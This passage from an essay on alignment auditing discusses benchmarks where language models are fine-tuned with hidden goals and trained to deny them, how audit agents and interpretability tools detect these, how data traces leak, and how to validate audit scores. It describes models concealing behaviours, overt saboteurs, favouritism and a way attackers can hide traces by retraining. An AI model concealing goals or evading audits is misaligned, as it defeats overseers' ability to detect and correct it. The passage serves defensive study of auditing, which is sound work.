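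Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. It trained half of them only to imitate evasive answers, and for the other half it also penalised admissions, which worked better. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

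The agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and trained to imitate evasive answers. It succeeded in 22.2% for the hardest group, which were trained on demonstrations and penalized for admitting their behaviours. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the same auditor's average score would have been different with a different mixture of training methods.

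With the most effective tool, a helper model wrote many text openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. The overall success rate was 58.0% with this tool, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chat, and it was over 80% on the models trained on documents. One would expect this if those models were reproducing their training documents. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) found direct evidence of such leakage in the benchmark's smaller models, which are based on Qwen. Of 18,584 texts written by models trained on documents, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker, although the prompts did not.

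In a sample of these leaks, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those stated the planted behaviour as a documented fact. These statements appeared in roughly 3% of all the texts, so an auditor who read 100 texts could expect to find the answer about three times. One commenter disputed Arcadia Alignment's wider claim that these models are badly damaged, but agreed that their quirks are too prominent for testing audits.

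A model can also reveal its training documents without showing the behaviour much. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the Qwen models before using them, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it. It also had to show it more often than ordinary Qwen, by a margin whose lower confidence limit exceeded 20 percentage points. An auditor who names the behaviour of one of the other six may be describing the training data more than the model.

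The usefulness of tools that read a model's internals depended heavily on how the model was trained. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and taught to imitate evasive answers. On models penalized for admissions, they lowered the rate by almost four points. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools on 12 models, none of which had been penalized this way. The tools may therefore have been partly fitted to the easier kind of model, although they also did little for models trained on demonstrations and taught to imitate evasive answers.

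Some successes involved more than reading traces. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because such users filled its training data. The agent followed up on this trace by comparing how the model treated people from different companies, which confirmed the favouritism.

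### Predicting behaviour instead of naming it

An auditor who understands a behaviour should be able to predict it in new situations. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models, each with a hidden rule for answering yes or no. In one scenario, the question is whether a model would violate a safety policy, given ten facts such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on. The rule depends on one to four of these facts. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

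Some of the models explained their rule correctly when prompted, and for these no tool beat asking. For the others, which gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools measure how much each fact affects the answer. Three other kinds of tool, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the input, whether or not the rule used them. Such tools could help an auditor name a topic without helping to predict a decision.

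These rules were also planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a line of code that picks a random number, and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error. When the investigators renamed them "a" and "b", it appeared in only one of 30 answers.

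The team collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. A change counted as effective if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved by at most 15. The agent could use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or a tool that describes activations in sentences. All three had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. The result held for two audited models and with predictors from three companies.

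Karvonen and colleagues report that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect. The sentences describing activations did so for only 0.6% of the effective changes.

This is the most direct evidence that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but the two tasks differ in more than the behaviour's origin. An auditor of a planted goal has to discover a behaviour, whereas this agent had already seen the behaviour in a transcript and only had to predict its cause. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second. A cleaner test would be to plant some of the same behaviours by fine-tuning and have the agent make the same predictions about them.

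### Where the comparison with trojans holds

A planted goal enters a model much as a trojan does. In both cases, someone trains a finished model further on narrow data and still has the original for comparison. The main warnings from trojan detection therefore apply to audits for planted goals. A detector may respond to the extra training instead of the planted behaviour, and its score may depend on the method used to plant that behaviour.

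The behaviours themselves are less alike. A trojan has a trigger and a target that its maker can write down, and scanners such as BAIT rely on a response that hardly changes from prompt to prompt. A model that favours one country might leave out an argument in one conversation and praise a treaty in another. There is no fixed output to search for, and perhaps no particular input that triggers this behaviour. There is also no equivalent of the attack success rate to confirm an exact answer, so benchmarks need a judge to decide whether a description is close enough.

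When a goal arises in ordinary training, there is also no version of the model that has the same abilities without the goal. A developer can compare the finished model with an earlier version, but the two differ in everything the model learned in between, including its skills and its manner. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results when their tools could compare a model with a reference, and they warn that many frontier models have no natural reference. They expect behaviours that enter earlier in training to be harder to find, although they tested only one late stage.

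The unwanted habits a model already has are the audit equivalent of natural triggers. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing habits, and they note that an agent may find these instead of the planted behaviour. The benchmark would count this as a failure, even though a developer would want to know about it. Agents can find unplanted behaviour, at least when it shows in conversation. For example, Anthropic's agents noticed Claude 4's tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state.

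### Traces as legitimate evidence

Someone who tampers with a real model may well leave the same traces as a researcher. If an employee secretly fine-tunes a model to favour a company, the training data will probably be narrow, and an auditor who recovers the topic of that data has found evidence of what the employee did. On this view, ignoring the traces would make audits harder for no good reason.

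Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, mainly warn against generalising from narrowly trained models, but they support part of this argument. They point out that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models on narrow data and deploy them, and that even frontier developers use much narrower data after pretraining than during it. They add that a future model's tendency to scheme might be prominent even when it has no occasion to scheme, so some goals that arise naturally could also leave visible traces.

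The argument is sound for audits that look for tampering. A trace can also reveal more than that someone trained the model. Minder and colleagues' agent identified the bad data or the odd behaviour from activation differences alone in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

Harmless fine-tuning also leaves traces in the activation differences, so an auditor who finds medical terms there can't tell from them alone whether someone built a medical assistant or planted a bias in one. A careful attacker can weaken the traces by training a second model on the first one's answers. An auditor who only needs to know whether anyone has changed a published model can compare the files and get an exact answer without interpretability tools.

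A high score on planted goals is much weaker evidence that a tool can detect a goal that arose in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues found hardly any readable trace of chat training, and chat training is closer than planting to how such a goal would arise. A tool that depends on traces might miss the goal completely.

### Checking an audit score

The most informative way to test how much of an audit score comes from the insertion is to compare the model with others that received harmless fine-tuning. These should start from the same original model and have the same number of training steps, type of data and any later training against admissions. For a model with false beliefs about baking, a good match would be one trained on the same number of documents with true facts about baking. An auditor who has only detected the topic will report a problem in both models.

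Published audits rarely include this kind of comparison. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two benign ones. But an audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one in four chance of flagging neither of those two.

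The choice of comparison models can greatly change a test result. Suppose a tool scores each model on how likely it is to have a hidden goal, and its AUROC is 0.99 on 100 models with planted goals and 100 untouched models. Its developers then replace the untouched models with 100 that received harmless fine-tuning of the same length, and the AUROC falls to 0.55, which chance alone could easily produce with groups of this size.

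Suppose also that the scores in each of the three groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that flags 5% of the untouched models would then flag 95% of those with planted goals, but also 93% of the harmlessly fine-tuned ones. If one in 100 fine-tuned models in a public library had a planted goal, about 1% of the flagged models would have one too, so a flag would give the library's operator almost no information, despite the 0.99.

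Even if the tool scored 0.55, it might be able to detect some goals, because the planted goals might have been too weak to affect the models' behaviour. The developers should check that the goals affect behaviour before any audit, as the screening of the Qwen models did. If they did, the developers would have to conclude that the 0.99 came almost entirely from detecting fine-tuning.

A score that holds up in this comparison may still depend on how the goal was planted. The developers should plant the same goal by several methods, including preference training and training on another model's answers, and adjust each until the behaviour is about equally strong. They should also leave at least one method out while tuning the tool and report its result separately. An average over all methods could hide a complete failure on the most realistic one.

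The audit should then be repeated without the original model or any close relative of it. Withholding only the version from just before the fine-tuning is not enough, because the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared their models with the pretrained version from before chat training. Developers who audit their own models have earlier versions, so they will want scores both with and without a comparison model.

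Finally, the auditor should predict what the model will do in situations that neither the training data nor the audit covered. For the model that favours one country, these might include a trade dispute, a request for a holiday destination and a chess problem, with some cases where the preference should make no difference. Knowing the topic alone may be enough to get many predictions right, so the auditor's results should be compared with those of a second predictor, which could be given only the name of the country. If the auditor does no better, the audit has recovered the subject of the training data but has not shown any further understanding of the goal.
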